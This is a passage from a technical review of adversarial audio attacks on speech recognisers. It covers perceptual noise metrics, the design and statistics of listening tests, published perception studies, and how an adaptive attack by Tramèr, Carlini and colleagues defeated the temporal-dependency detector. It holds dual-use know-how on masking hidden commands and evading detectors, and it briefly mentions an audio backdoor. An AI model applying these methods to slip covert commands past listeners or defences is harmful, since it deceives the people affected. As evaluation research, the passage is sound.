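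The simplest measure is the perturbation's largest sample, known as its maximum amplitude or $L_\infty$ norm. Attackers often use it as a limit because they can enforce it by clipping each sample. Relative loudness, the decibel figure that Carlini and Wagner used, compares this peak with the carrier's. Lin, Tseng and Tsao (2022), in *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples*, write it as

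$$\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\max_t |\delta_t|}{\max_t |x_t|}$$

*Audio Adversarial Examples: Attacks Using Vocal Masks* (2021) also reports relative loudness in decibels but calculates it from intensities instead of peaks, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

Like SNR, these measures ignore frequency. Suppose the carrier is again a steady 70 dB tone at 1 kHz, and an attacker adds a 40 dB tone at one of two frequencies. The thresholds come from the formulas of Qin and colleagues.

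| | Added tone at 1,170 Hz | Added tone at 3,300 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| SNR | 30 dB | 30 dB |
| Relative loudness | −30 dB | −30 dB |
| Hearing threshold at that frequency | 45.7 dB | −5 dB |
| Level relative to the threshold | 5.7 dB below | 45 dB above |

The two perturbations have the same energy and peak. The model predicts that the carrier hides the lower tone, while the higher tone is far enough from the carrier in frequency to be heard as a clear whistle.

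A large perturbation can also sound harmless. Duan, Qu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Perception-Aware Attack* that adding a copy of a song to itself only turns up the volume. The SNR is 0 dB, but the song is just 6 dB louder. White noise at the same SNR would have as much energy as the music.

### Scores that predict quality ratings

PESQ, standardised in 2001, was built to test telephone systems. It lines up a processed recording with the original, compares them using a model of hearing, and predicts how listeners would rate the quality. A high score means the speech should sound good to a phone user, but they might still hear a faint hiss.

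PESQ and SNR can rank two attacks differently by how well they are hidden. Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, made DeepSpeech transcribe 100 recordings as "open the door", with and without a penalty based on the masking threshold. The penalty lowered the SNR from 27.9 to 24.1 dB, which means about 2.4 times as much noise energy, but raised PESQ from 3.3 to 4.0. This should happen if the attack moves its noise to frequencies where the carrier masks it.

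Szurley and Kolter used PESQ instead of listeners. They inferred that the altered speech would sound identical to the original because it scored near the maximum of 4.5. The score is weak evidence for this because the attack and PESQ both rely on models of hearing and may share the same errors.

DNSMOS, which Liao and colleagues used, is a neural network that predicts how people would rate a noisy recording. Its P.835 version gives separate scores for the speech, the background noise and the overall quality. The network is itself vulnerable to attack. Lin and colleagues searched for small changes to push its good scores down to 1 and its poor scores up to 5. In their example, a perturbation with a relative loudness of −36 dB lowered all three scores from around 4 to about 1.

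An attacker could use the same method to get an undeservedly good score. DNSMOS is therefore poor evidence if the attack optimised for it, as STOI was in Schwarzer and colleagues' targeted attack. Training on altered recordings more than halved the errors but didn't eliminate them.

### How well the measures match listeners

Several studies have compared these measures with people's ratings, usually by Spearman correlation. The correlation is 1 if the measure ranks the clips in the same order as the listeners do, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

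Duan and colleagues altered 60 five-second music clips by adding noise or extra notes, then asked 35 students to rate how much the altered clips differed from the originals. The correlation with the ratings was 0.39 for the $L_2$ norm (the square root of the perturbation's energy), 0.09 for maximum amplitude and 0.01 for signal-to-noise ratio. A model that combined changes in pitch, rhythm, timbre and loudness reached 0.96, but unlike the other measures, it was fitted to these listeners' ratings.

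*E2E-VGuard* limits the $L_2$ norm of its perturbations because of this result. The $L_2$ norm did best among the norms in that study, but its correlation of 0.39 is still weak. The correlation was also measured on music, whereas *E2E-VGuard* protects speech.

*Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023) provides evidence for speech from thirty students, who compared 90 altered clips with the originals. The table gives the correlations, with signs adjusted so that positive values mean agreement with the listeners. NISQA is another neural network that predicts speech quality.

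| Measure | Noise | Environmental sounds | Changed pitch or tempo | All clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_2$ norm | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Maximum amplitude | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| SNR | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| NISQA | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

Three of the four measures ranked noisy clips well, but none worked for changes in pitch or tempo, or for all the clips together. Perturbation size is therefore a more defensible way to compare two noise attacks than to compare a noise attack with one that changes prosody or reverberation.

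The low correlation for SNR on noisy clips is odd, because the students' average ratings improved steadily as SNR rose. With only 30 clips of each kind, the true correlation could be anywhere from near zero to about 0.66. The students also rated how similar the speakers sounded, which is different from whether they could hear noise.

A larger study of music also found weak agreement between existing measures and listeners' judgements. In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) had 200 volunteers judge clips with six kinds of alteration, including noise, pitch shifts and changes of speed. In one task, the volunteers heard an original and two altered versions and chose the version closer to the original. SNR had a correlation of 0.26 with their choices, PEMO-Q, which models hearing, had 0.31, and the best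 existing measure had 0.44. A network that Liu and colleagues trained to measure similarity reached 0.65.

All three studies used simulated perturbations, such as random noise, instead of the output of real attacks on recognisers. Many of these perturbations were also easy to hear. The correlations are therefore weak evidence about perturbations close to the limit of hearing, which an attacker who wants to go unnoticed would use.

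### Telling two recordings apart

The most direct way to test whether a perturbation is audible is to ask people to tell the altered file from the original. Schwarzer and colleagues used one such test, the ABX test, in which listeners match a third clip to one of the two files. Listeners who guess are right half the time.

Suppose a listener gets 12 of 16 trials right. The probability of doing at least that well by guessing is

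$$p = \frac{\binom{16}{12} + \binom{16}{13} + \binom{16}{14} + \binom{16}{15} + \binom{16}{16}}{2^{16}} = \frac{1820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1}{65{,}536} \approx 0.038$$

This is below the usual cutoff of 0.05, so the result counts as evidence that the listener heard a difference. Eleven correct answers would not be enough, because a listener who was guessing would get at least eleven right about 10.5% of the time.

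A failed test is much weaker evidence that the perturbation is inaudible. A listener who hears the difference in a quarter of the trials and guesses in the rest will be right 62.5% of the time on average, but has only a 22% chance of reaching 12 out of 16. Testing more people raises the risk of a false positive. If 20 people all guess, there is a 54% chance that at least one will reach 12, so researchers should analyse the whole group instead of picking out the best listener.

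In a same-different test, people hear two clips and say whether they are identical. Some pairs must be identical, since people often report differences that aren't there. Lin and colleagues gave 35 people 21 altered pairs and nine identical ones. Ten people reported a difference in one of the identical pairs, as many as for any altered pair. Without the identical pairs for comparison, the differences people reported in the altered pairs would have looked like detections.

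Lin and colleagues concluded that the participants were probably guessing, because nobody got more than 17 of the 30 pairs right and flipping a coin would give an average of 15. However, the score also depends on how willing a person is to say "different". Someone who always said "identical" would get nine right, and someone who always said "different" would get 21.

A cautious listener might say "different" for only eight pairs, all of them altered. This listener would also get 17 right and count as a guesser. But if the listener had picked eight pairs at random, the chance that all eight were altered would be only 3.5%.

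### Separating hearing from caution

Hearing researchers deal with this problem by calculating sensitivity, written $d'$ and pronounced "d-prime". In a yes-no test, people hear one clip at a time and say whether it is altered. The hit rate $H$ is the share of altered clips that a listener calls altered, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of unaltered clips that the listener calls altered. Then

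$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A value of 0 means that the listener can't tell the clips apart.

| Listener | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Calculation | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to say "altered" | 60% | 20% | 0.25 − (−0.84) | 1.09 |
| Cautious | 30% | 5% | −0.52 − (−1.64) | 1.12 |

The first listener catches twice as many attacks, but the two are about equally good at hearing them. Reporting only hit rates could make the second listener's caution look like evidence that the attack is well hidden. If either rate is exactly 0% or 100%, $z$ is infinite, so researchers usually adjust the rate slightly before calculating $z$.

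The formula differs for other tests. If listeners hear both versions and pick the original, $d'$ is $\sqrt{2}\,z(p)$, where $p$ is the share of correct choices. In Qin and colleagues' test, listeners chose correctly 89% of the time for the masked attack designed to work in rooms, which gives a $d'$ of about 1.7.

### A standard for small defects

*Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (BS.1116, 2015), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, sets out a more demanding test. The test is for defects so small that people can't detect them without strict experimental controls.

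The listener can switch freely between three clips. Clip A is the labelled original. Clips B and C are the altered version and an unlabelled copy of the original, called the hidden reference, in random order. The listener grades B and C against A, from 5.0 for an imperceptible difference to 1.0 for a very annoying one. The researcher then subtracts the hidden reference's grade from the altered clip's. If the listener can't tell the two clips apart, these differences average out to about zero.

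The ITU recommends using only expert listeners for this test and allows researchers to drop people whose grades are no better than guessing. Before researchers accept a result of "no difference", it also requires them to show that the experiment could have detected one, for example by including anchors, which are clips with known defects. Here the anchors should have defects that experts can hear but untrained people can't. If the listeners miss these defects, their failure to hear the attack is weak evidence that it is inaudible.

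### Why MUSHRA suits louder changes

MUSHRA, which Eisenhofer and colleagues used to test Dompteur, is meant for larger defects. ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), or BS.1534, defines the procedure. Each trial has a labelled original, a hidden copy of it, at least two anchors and the clips under test. The standard anchors are copies of the original with everything above 3.5 or 7 kHz filtered out. Listeners can switch between all the clips, and they score each one from 0 to 100, in bands from "bad" to "excellent". Under the sample instructions, they must give at least one clip 100, because the original is among them.

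The ITU recommends excluding listeners who score the hidden reference below 90 on more than 15% of the test items, and those who score the 7 kHz anchor above 90 that often. These rules screen out listeners who are careless or can't hear obvious defects.

The screening rules for MUSHRA listening tests don't exclude people who can't hear small changes. A listener could mistake the altered clip for the original every time, giving it 100 and the hidden copy of the original 91, and still pass. Scores for barely audible changes also crowd together at the top of the scale. The ITU regards scores between 20 and 80 as ideal and warns that a test may be invalid if most of the clips score between 80 and 100.

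The standard anchors also fit adversarial speech badly. Speech recordings for recognisers usually stop at 8 kHz, so the 7 kHz anchor loses only the top eighth of their frequency range and may sound almost unchanged. The ITU advises against using this anchor to exclude listeners if more than a quarter of them score it above 90. The anchors sound muffled, which is a poor match for the noise that attacks add. Eisenhofer and colleagues made their own anchor, which had to sound like the attacked recordings but noisier.

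The ITU prefers MUSHRA anchors that resemble the defects under test, but the choice of anchor can change the scores. A noisy attack may seem tolerable next to a very harsh anchor, so a score of 60 in one test need not mean the same as 60 in another.

MUSHRA can still provide good evidence for Dompteur's claim. If people consistently score attacked recordings far below the hidden reference, they must be hearing a difference. But if the scores are about equal, the difference may be too small for this test to detect.

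A mean opinion score (MOS) has a similar limit. Listeners typically rate each clip from 1 to 5, without the original to compare it with, and the researcher averages the ratings. The average measures how good the clip sounds, but listeners may rate a clip highly even if they heard a faint noise in it.

### Listeners, headphones and volume

The best choice of listeners depends on the claim being tested. Researchers who claim that nobody can hear an attack should test it on trained listeners with good headphones in a quiet room, since they are the most likely to hear it. A defender who claims that attacks are clearly audible needs to test untrained listeners with ordinary equipment. Excluding people with poor hearing would make the defence look better than it is for the public. The ITU cautions that results from its expert panels are not primarily meant to be extended to the general public.

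Some defects are easier to hear through headphones and others through loudspeakers, so the ITU requires all listeners in a MUSHRA test to use the same kind of equipment. Playback volume also changes what people can hear, so the ITU sets a reference level of 78 dBA, a measure of sound level weighted for the ear's sensitivity, and allows listeners to adjust it by no more than 4 dB.

Duan and colleagues gave all their participants the same earphones and starting volume, while Liu and colleagues' volunteers used their own headphones. Crowdsourced tests, which people take online for a small payment, give researchers even less control. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) calls for soundproof rooms and controlled headphones before anyone claims that an attack is imperceptible. Its own crowdsourced test examined only whether the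 altered audio was plausible. Crowdsourced listeners suit that question better because their varied equipment and surroundings are closer to everyday use.

The test page can also show participants a difference they are meant to judge by ear. Ettenhofer and colleagues embedded their clips with SoundCloud, whose player shows a small picture of each waveform, so participants comparing two clips could have seen a difference between them.

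### Matching the test to the claim

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ABX or same-different | The perturbation is audible by comparison | Whether anyone would notice it without the original |
| BS.1116 | Experts can hear it, and how much it bothers them | Whether untrained people would notice it |
| Yes-no test with single clips | People can detect it when they are listening for it | Whether they would remark on it without prompting |
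| MOS | How good the clip sounds | Whether people heard a faint change |
| MUSHRA | A clear loss of quality compared with the original | Whether a small change is inaudible |
| Transcription | Whether people understood the hidden command | Whether they heard noise |
| Open question after an unrelated task | Whether people noticed anything | Whether they could have heard it by comparison |

Researchers can combine several of these tests by asking increasingly specific questions. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) describes a survey that played each altered clip three times. People first said whether they had heard anything abnormal, then whether they had heard any words, and finally which of eight phrases they thought the clip contained. With 25 people per clip, about three should pick the right phrase by luck. The order matters because anyone who has seen the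 phrase may "hear" it in the noise. The participants knew to listen for an attack, so even the first question didn't measure whether they would notice something abnormal unprompted.

### What an unsuspecting person would notice

A side-by-side comparison makes a perturbation much easier to detect than in everyday use. The ITU recommends near-instant switching between clips because memory for sound is unreliable beyond the short term. Listeners can then compare the same syllable in both versions. Someone who plays a video or hears a voice message has only the altered version and would have to judge it against a general idea of how such recordings sound.

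Test participants also know that something may be wrong, can often replay the clip, and have no other task. An unsuspecting person may be busy and may assume a hiss comes from a cheap microphone.

To measure whether people notice a perturbation, researchers could give them an ordinary task with the recording, such as answering questions about what the speaker said, and ask only afterwards whether anything had seemed unusual. Each person can take part only once, since the question reveals the test's purpose, so such studies need many participants. If none of 30 people mention the perturbation, the share of people who would notice it could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

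## What listeners heard in tests of adversarial audio

In published listening tests, people could often tell an "imperceptible" attack from the original when they compared the two, but they seldom made out the hidden command. Most tests used few recordings, and one compared its attack only with another attack. The largest test evaluated the Dompteur defence with 355 listeners, but its main statistic is weak evidence of whether the defence made attacks more audible.

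### Hearing the noise

Qin and colleagues gave listeners three different tasks, which makes their study especially useful. They recruited 80 people online, asked them to wear headphones, and dropped three who got obvious questions wrong. Each person did one of these tasks 20 times:

- Listen to a single clip and say whether it has any background noise, such as static or echo.
- Listen to two versions of a clip and pick the more natural one.
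- Listen to two clips and say whether they are identical.

The clips included originals, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and the team's own attack, which hides its noise under the masking threshold. One version of the hidden attack works only when the attacker feeds the file straight into the recogniser. People who heard this version by itself reported noise in 23% of clips, compared with 19% of originals and 66% of clips from Carlini and Wagner's attack. When they heard it next to the original, they picked out the original 66% of the time. They called 76% of these pairs identical, compared with 85% of pairs that were identical.

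Qin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the 23% and the 19%, but listeners may still have heard a difference. If the team split people and clips evenly, each percentage comes from about 170 answers. The true gap could then be anywhere from 5 percentage points in the opposite direction to 13 points in the expected direction.

The team ran the same tasks on attacks built to survive the echoes of a simulated room. Listeners reported noise in 83% of the masked attacks and 6% of the originals, and they picked the original 89% of the time. Masking still helped, because without it listeners reported noise in every attacked clip and picked the original 97% of the time.

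The originals in both rounds came from the same collection of audiobooks, yet listeners reported noise in 19% of them in one round and 6% in the other. Qin and colleagues suggest that hearing obviously noisy clips made the clean ones sound cleaner. Sensitivity, $d'$, allows for this shift in the baseline. For the hidden attack built for rooms,

$$d' = z(0.83) - z(0.06) = 0.95 + 1.55 \approx 2.5$$

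from single clips, compared with the 1.7 already calculated from pairs. For the version built for direct input, the two figures are only 0.1 and 0.6.

Ettenhofer et al. gave similar tasks to 25 colleagues and friends, most in quiet surroundings and about two-thirds wearing headphones. They called 82% of the originals clean, compared with 36% of the attacks hidden by masking and 14% of the attacks made with a version of Carlini and Wagner's method. The table shows results from both studies, with $d'$ calculated from all listeners' pooled answers.

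| Study and attack | Altered clips called noisy | Clean clips called noisy | $d'$, single clips | Original picked from a pair | $d'$, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner's attack | 66% | 19% | 1.3 | 82% | 1.3 |
| Qin and colleagues, hidden | 23% | 19% | 0.1 | 66% | 0.6 |
| Qin and colleagues, hidden and built for rooms | 83% | 6% | 2.5 | 89% | 1.7 |
| Ettenhofer and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner's method | 86% | 18% | 2.0 | 80% | 1.2 |
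| Ettenhofer and colleagues, hidden | 64% | 18% | 1.3 | 80% | 1.2 |
| Ettenhofer and colleagues, hidden and built for rooms | 94% | 18% | 2.5 | 86% | 1.5 |

In both studies, masking made attacks harder to spot in single clips, and designing them to work when played in a room made them easy to spot again. Their results differ on how well masking works. Listeners called clean clips noisy about equally often in both studies (19% and 18%), so a greater tendency to report noise can't explain the gap between 23% and 64%. Ettenhofer's listeners were also better at spotting attacks made with Carlini and Wagner's method, so they may have had better hearing, better equipment or easier clips. Each of their percentages comes from about 50 answers about only two clips, so one unusually noisy clip could have shifted it a lot.

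In theory, tests with single clips and tests with pairs should give the same $d'$, but for several of the louder attacks, pairs give a clearly lower figure. Another result from Ettenhofer and colleagues suggests why. Nobody judged a recording made with Carlini and Wagner's method to be identical to its original, but in 20% of pairs people picked the attacked file as the original. Asking people to find the original can therefore understate how audible an attack is, because they can hear that two files differ without knowing which one was altered.

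The study also shows that signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) can fail to predict what people hear. In the paper's results, SNR was worse with masking, although the summary states that it was better. The average SNR was 22.7 dB for Carlini and Wagner's method and 7.1 dB for the hidden attack, which therefore had about 37 times as much noise energy for the same speech. Yet when listeners ranked four attacks by quality, with 1 as the best, the hidden attack averaged 1.18 and Carlini and Wagner's method averaged 2.58.

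### Near the limit of hearing

The 15 audio researchers who took Schwarzer and colleagues' ABX test were right 59% of the time, which sounds closer to guessing than the 66% in Qin's study. But ABX is a harder task, because it relies more on memory. Write $P(u)$ for the share of a normal curve that lies below $u$. A standard formula for the expected share of correct answers is

$$p = P\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)P\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2}\right) + P\!\left(-\tfrac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)P\!\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2}\right)$$

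A score of 59% corresponds to a $d'$ of about 0.9, higher than the 0.6 for Qin's hidden attack in pairs. The researchers had high-quality equipment, which may explain some of the difference. The estimate is also very uncertain, since the test's lower bound was 47.8% correct, just below the 50% expected from guessing.

*GhostWord* (2026) tested a different kind of attack, a backdoor, in which the attacker tampers with a recogniser's training data so that it later mishears speech containing a particular faint disturbance. Twenty people listened to 50 altered clips and tried to pick the disturbed word from three candidates, with "None" also an option. They were right 42.4% of the time, which *GhostWord* treats as a sign that the disturbance is hard to locate.

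However, guessing among the four options would be right 25% of the time, or 33% after ruling out "None". The result is consistent with listeners hearing the disturbance in roughly 14% to 23% of clips and guessing in the rest. They had no original for comparison, but the question told them what to listen for.

### Quieter than another attack

Comparing two attacks can show which is noisier, but not whether people can hear the quieter one. In *Beyond $L_p$ clipping*, Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2021) tested an attack that adjusts each frequency of its noise to fit the masking threshold. They asked 100 crowdworkers with headsets to compare it with Carlini and Wagner's attack on six recordings and say which clip was noisier.

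Depending on the recording, between 83% and 97% of listeners chose Carlini and Wagner's clip as the noisier one, between 3% and 10% chose the new attack's clip, and the rest heard no difference. This is strong evidence that the new attack is less noisy on these six recordings. But the listeners never heard a clean original, so the test can't support the paper's description of the noise as "largely imperceptible".

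In Qin's tests, listeners preferred Qin's hidden attack to Carlini and Wagner's attack 83% of the time, and they preferred the clean original to Carlini and Wagner's attack 82% of the time. The hidden attack seemed as good as clean speech when each was compared only with a noisy attack, but listeners could still tell it from clean speech more often than chance.

Abdullah and colleagues included four pairs of identical clips to check that people were paying attention. They don't report how often people heard a difference in these pairs. That figure would have shown how far to trust the other answers. Half the participants finished the survey in less than 3.62 minutes.

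Schönherr and colleagues avoided the problem by including the original in their MUSHRA test. Thirty people wearing headphones in a soundproofed room rated versions of nine recordings, three each of speech, music and birdsong. The versions of each recording included the original, an attack without masking as the anchor, and hidden attacks with tolerances of 0, 20 and 40 dB above the threshold.

The team excluded three listeners under the usual MUSHRA rules, which include a rule against rating the anchor too highly. In this test the anchor was itself an attack, so that rule could exclude people because they didn't hear the attack's noise. Even if all three were excluded for this reason, the effect on the results was probably small.

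The remaining 27 people rated the hidden attacks clearly above the anchor, so masking helped. They nearly always gave the original 100 and normally rated the hidden attacks lower, so most attacks were still audible in a direct comparison. The exception was one birdsong recording, where the hidden attacks often scored above 80 and close to the original.

The tolerance made surprisingly little difference. Attacks with zero tolerance scored slightly higher on average than the others, but only the difference from 40 dB was statistically significant. Schönherr and colleagues point out that attacks with a lower tolerance need more optimisation steps, and the noise each step can add may cancel part of the advantage of a stricter threshold.

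### Making out the command

Listeners were much better at hearing noise than at understanding hidden commands. Schönherr and colleagues had 22 people, none of them native English speakers, transcribe 21 clips. Nine were originals, nine were attacks, and three contained only the perturbation, without the speech that normally covers it. Listeners could replay each clip as often as they liked.

Listeners got 12.59% of words wrong in the original clips and 12.61% in the adversarial ones, so the noise did not make the speech harder to follow. The only words that matched a hidden command were short, common ones such as "is" and "the", which were also in the original speech. Nobody heard any speech in the clips that contained only the perturbation. This is better evidence that the command was unintelligible than a test that includes the original speech, which could distract listeners from the command.

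*Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* reports similar results for louder attacks meant to work through a loudspeaker. Between 32% and 56% of listeners heard something abnormal in each of its four attacked clips, but nobody made out the target phrase. When shown a list of possible phrases, only one of the 25 listeners for each clip picked the right one.

Most listeners answered "not sure". Across the four clips, 32 answers named a phrase and four of them were correct, which is the rate expected from guessing among the eight phrases. The figures for abnormal sounds are harder to interpret because there is no matching figure for clean clips.

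The same paper cites a test of CommanderSong, an attack that hides commands in songs. About 65% of listeners noticed abnormal noise, but only 2.2% realised that the lyrics had changed.

*Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) tested another attack that uses songs. Listeners heard the clips through a loudspeaker and labelled each one "normal audio", "noisy audio" or "audio with background speech". They labelled 72% of the attacks as noisy, 13% as normal and 15% as having background speech. People who heard speech tried to write it down, then listened and tried again, but they recognised only 3.7% of the commands. The percentages fit a total of 190 answers, which would mean people recognised seven commands.

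Ettenhofer and colleagues asked people to write down any words they heard in the background. All 25 transcribed the original speech correctly, and three also heard something else. Two heard extra words in the hidden attack built for rooms but couldn't identify them. The third correctly heard "please" from the command "please open the door", in an attack made with Carlini and Wagner's method.

Nobody identified a word in the attacks that used masking, but each person heard only one of five versions, so about five people heard each attack. In such a small group, a command that one listener in five could partly make out might easily have gone unrecognised.

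### Why transcription can miss what people understand

A person may recognise part of a message without being able to write it down. *Can you hear me now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2020) showed that this happens with an older kind of attack, which removes features of spoken commands that people rely on but the recogniser doesn't use. The results sounded like noise, and nobody in the original study of the attack could transcribe them.

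The psychologists Lepori and Firestone made new clips with the same method and ran five online experiments with 100 people each. They fixed their hypotheses and analyses in advance. In one experiment, listeners heard the same distorted clip played forwards and backwards and had to say which version contained English. This is a strict comparison because the two versions have the same length, loudness and frequencies.

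Lepori and Firestone found that listeners could tell distorted speech from matched non-speech, identify the missing last word of a familiar distorted phrase, such as "It is no use crying over", and solve simple sums spoken in the distorted voice. The results remained statistically significant when the analysis included people who had failed attention or audio checks.

These commands have no carrier audio to mask them, so they should be easier to understand than a perturbation hidden under speech, and the experiments don't show that people understand masked attacks. They still weaken any conclusion that relies on transcription alone, because a user who recognises only "door" in a burst of noise may still guess what is about to happen.

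*Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* asked listeners to choose from a list of phrases, which is a more sensitive test than transcription, but their answers still looked like guessing. With 25 people per clip, the test could have missed a small effect. The evidence is fairly consistent across studies that listeners who get no hints seldom understand hidden commands.

### What 355 people heard in attacks on Dompteur

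Eisenhofer and colleagues ran their MUSHRA test online, and the 355 listeners used headphones or loudspeakers. Each person rated six sets of clips, two each of speech, music and birdsong. A set contained:

1. the original
2. a hidden attack on undefended Kaldi
3. an adaptive attack on Dompteur with a filter margin of 0 dB
4. the same with a margin of 6 dB
5. the same with a margin of 12 dB
6. an anchor, which combined noise from the attacks and had an SNRseg at least 6 dB lower than any of them.

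The main analysis tested whether average ratings differed between the six kinds of clip. It gave $F(5, 12780) = 8335.6$, where $F$ compares the variation between the six averages with the variation within each kind of clip. The effect size was 0.765, so the kind of clip accounted for 76.5% of all variation in the ratings. Eisenhofer and colleagues concluded that Dompteur forces perturbations into the range that people can hear.

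That conclusion doesn't follow from this test, because the six clips include the untouched original and a deliberately bad anchor. Those two can produce a huge effect by themselves. Suppose listeners gave the original 100 on average, the anchor 0 and all four attacks 50, with a standard deviation of 16 points for each kind of clip. The variance of the six averages is 833 and the variance within each kind is 256, so the effect size is

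$$\frac{833}{833 + 256} = 0.765$$

This matches the published figure, although in the example Dompteur made no difference to how the attacks sounded.

The analysis also treated the ratings as independent. The second number in brackets after $F$ is 12,780, which is the total number of ratings (355 people × 36 ratings each). One person's ratings are related, so they provide less information than ratings from 36 different people. Correcting for this would probably not overturn such a large overall effect.

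The small number of recordings is a bigger limitation. More listeners give a better estimate of how people rate these six recordings, but they can't show whether attacks on other recordings sound the same.

The researchers needed to compare the attacks on Dompteur with the attack on Kaldi to support the claim. They plotted the ratings for each kind of clip, but only for people who used loudspeakers, and they reported neither the averages nor a test of this comparison.

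In a second analysis, which provides indirect evidence, Eisenhofer and colleagues fitted a straight line to predict the rating from the kind of clip. The standardised coefficients were −0.905 for speech, −0.871 for music and −0.830 for birdsong. Squaring these gives the share of variation that the line explains: 82%, 76% and 69%, respectively.

The use of a single coefficient suggests that they numbered the clips from 1 to 6, presumably in the order listed above. These numbers lie 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 below and above their average, and the squares of those distances add up to 17.5. If listeners had rated the attack on Kaldi (clip 2) the same as the 12 dB attack on Dompteur (clip 5), those two clips would add nothing to the trend. Their share of the total, $2 \times 1.5^2 = 4.5$, would drop out, and the line could explain at most

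$$\frac{17.5 - 4.5}{17.5} = 74\%$$

The figures for speech and music exceed this limit. If the numbering is right, listeners must have rated the 12 dB attacks on Dompteur lower than the attacks on Kaldi. The figure for birdsong is below the limit, so it doesn't show whether they did.

This supports Dompteur's claim for the recordings in the test, but few recordings were eligible. The researchers could use only recordings on which the attacks had succeeded against all four systems, and from these they chose the ones with the least noise at 12 dB. Only two speech attacks had succeeded at 12 dB, so both were used. Based on the published success counts, at most three music recordings and five birdsong recordings could have qualified.

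The noise in the two speech attacks had roughly 20 and 60 times the energy of the speech. Listeners were almost certain to hear it, so the test adds little to the SNRseg figures at this margin. Ratings at 0 dB would be more informative, because attacks on speech always worked there and were much quieter, but the straight-line analysis can't isolate those ratings.

In the AdvReverb listening test, masked noise became much easier to spot once the attack got past a filter similar to Dompteur's. This is more direct evidence of the filter's effect than Dompteur's overall $F$ test.

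### Noticing without being asked

None of these studies measured whether listeners would remark on an attack unprompted. Qin and colleagues came fairly close when they played single clips, because they did not explain the study's purpose or provide the original for comparison. But they asked directly about background noise, and each listener judged 20 clips in a row.

More recent tests, such as Liao and colleagues' test with ten volunteers, also direct listeners' attention to the sound. In *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures* (2026), 112 students rated how audible the noise was on a scale from 1 to 7. The perturbations all had the same energy, so the ratings are a fairer comparison of noise in different parts of the spectrum, but the students still had to listen for noise.

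To test whether people notice altered audio without being told to listen for it, researchers need to give them an ordinary task. Schönherr's transcription test could supply that task if each person heard one recording instead of 21 clips, three of which contained only the perturbation. A control group would transcribe the clean recording to show how often people report something unusual in unaltered audio.

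Such a test would probably add little for the loudest attacks on Dompteur. It would be most useful for Qin's hidden attack and for Dompteur at small margins, where the noise is much quieter.

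## When a test against an adaptive attacker can be trusted

Researchers who propose a defence usually also design the adaptive attack that tests it. If the attack fails, either the defence is strong or the attack is weak, and the failure rate alone doesn't show which. The attack was weak in the case of temporal dependency, an audio defence that passed its designers' adaptive tests. Other researchers then defeated it completely with an attack that closely resembled one of those tests.

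### The tests that temporal dependency passed

In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) proposed a defence that transcribes each recording twice, once whole and once cut short. It flags the recording if the short transcript differs too much from the matching part of the full one.

The detector compares the transcript of a recording's first half with the matching part of the full transcript. For ordinary speech, the two usually agree. DeepSpeech transcribed one recording as "then good bye said the rats and they went home", and its first half as "then good bye said the raps". An attack optimised on a whole recording may not work on half of it. One altered recording produced the transcript "this is an adversarial example" when played whole, but its first half produced "thes on adequate". The detector had an AUC of about 0.93 against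 attackers who ignored the defence.

Yang and colleagues then tried three kinds of adaptive attack:

- The segment attack altered only the first part of the recording. It succeeded in 2% of 50 attempts.
- The concatenation attack altered the two parts separately and joined them. It failed because the recogniser transcribed the joined recording differently from its parts.
- The combination attack optimised one perturbation for both transcripts at once.

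The combination attack did best. The table gives the detector's AUC when it measured differences by word error rate. An AUC of 0.5 means the detector was guessing.

| Part of the recording the defender transcribes | Attacker prepared for 1/2 | Attacker prepared for 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 |
|---|---|---|
| First 1/2 | 0.607 | 0.665 |
| First 2/3 | 0.957 | 0.653 |
| First 3/4 | not reported | 0.633 |
| Random, between 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.889 | 0.785 |

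The detector performed close to chance when the attacker knew where it would cut the recording. It performed better when the cut was random, and Yang and colleagues relied on that result to conclude that temporal dependency resists adaptive attacks.

### The attack that defeated it

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined 13 published defences, and this defence was the only one for audio. They suspected an error in its original test because the attack often failed even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. Such an attack should always succeed once the perturbation is large enough.

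Their own attack minimised

$$\ell(x',\,t) + \ell(x'_k,\,t_l)$$

where $x'$ is the altered recording, $x'_k$ is its first part, $t$ is the target phrase and $t_l$ is the first $l$ characters of that phrase. They set $l$ to the number of characters that the recogniser currently outputs for the first part. If the target is "browse to evil dot com" and the first half currently produces 11 characters, the attack pushes that half towards "browse to e".

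Pushing the short transcript towards the start of the current full transcript, instead of towards $t_l$, would match the detector's comparison but make the two parts of the loss conflict early in the search. At that stage, the full transcript still contains the original speech, so one part would pull towards the original words and the other towards the target.

To handle the random cut, Tramèr and colleagues optimised for cuts at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 at the same time, and the result also worked for cuts in between. Whenever both transcripts were right, they lowered the cap on the perturbation and continued optimising. The attack produced the target phrase and fooled the detector every time. The median peak of the perturbation was 46 units of 16-bit audio, compared with 41 for the undefended recogniser, so the defence made attacks only about 1 dB louder.

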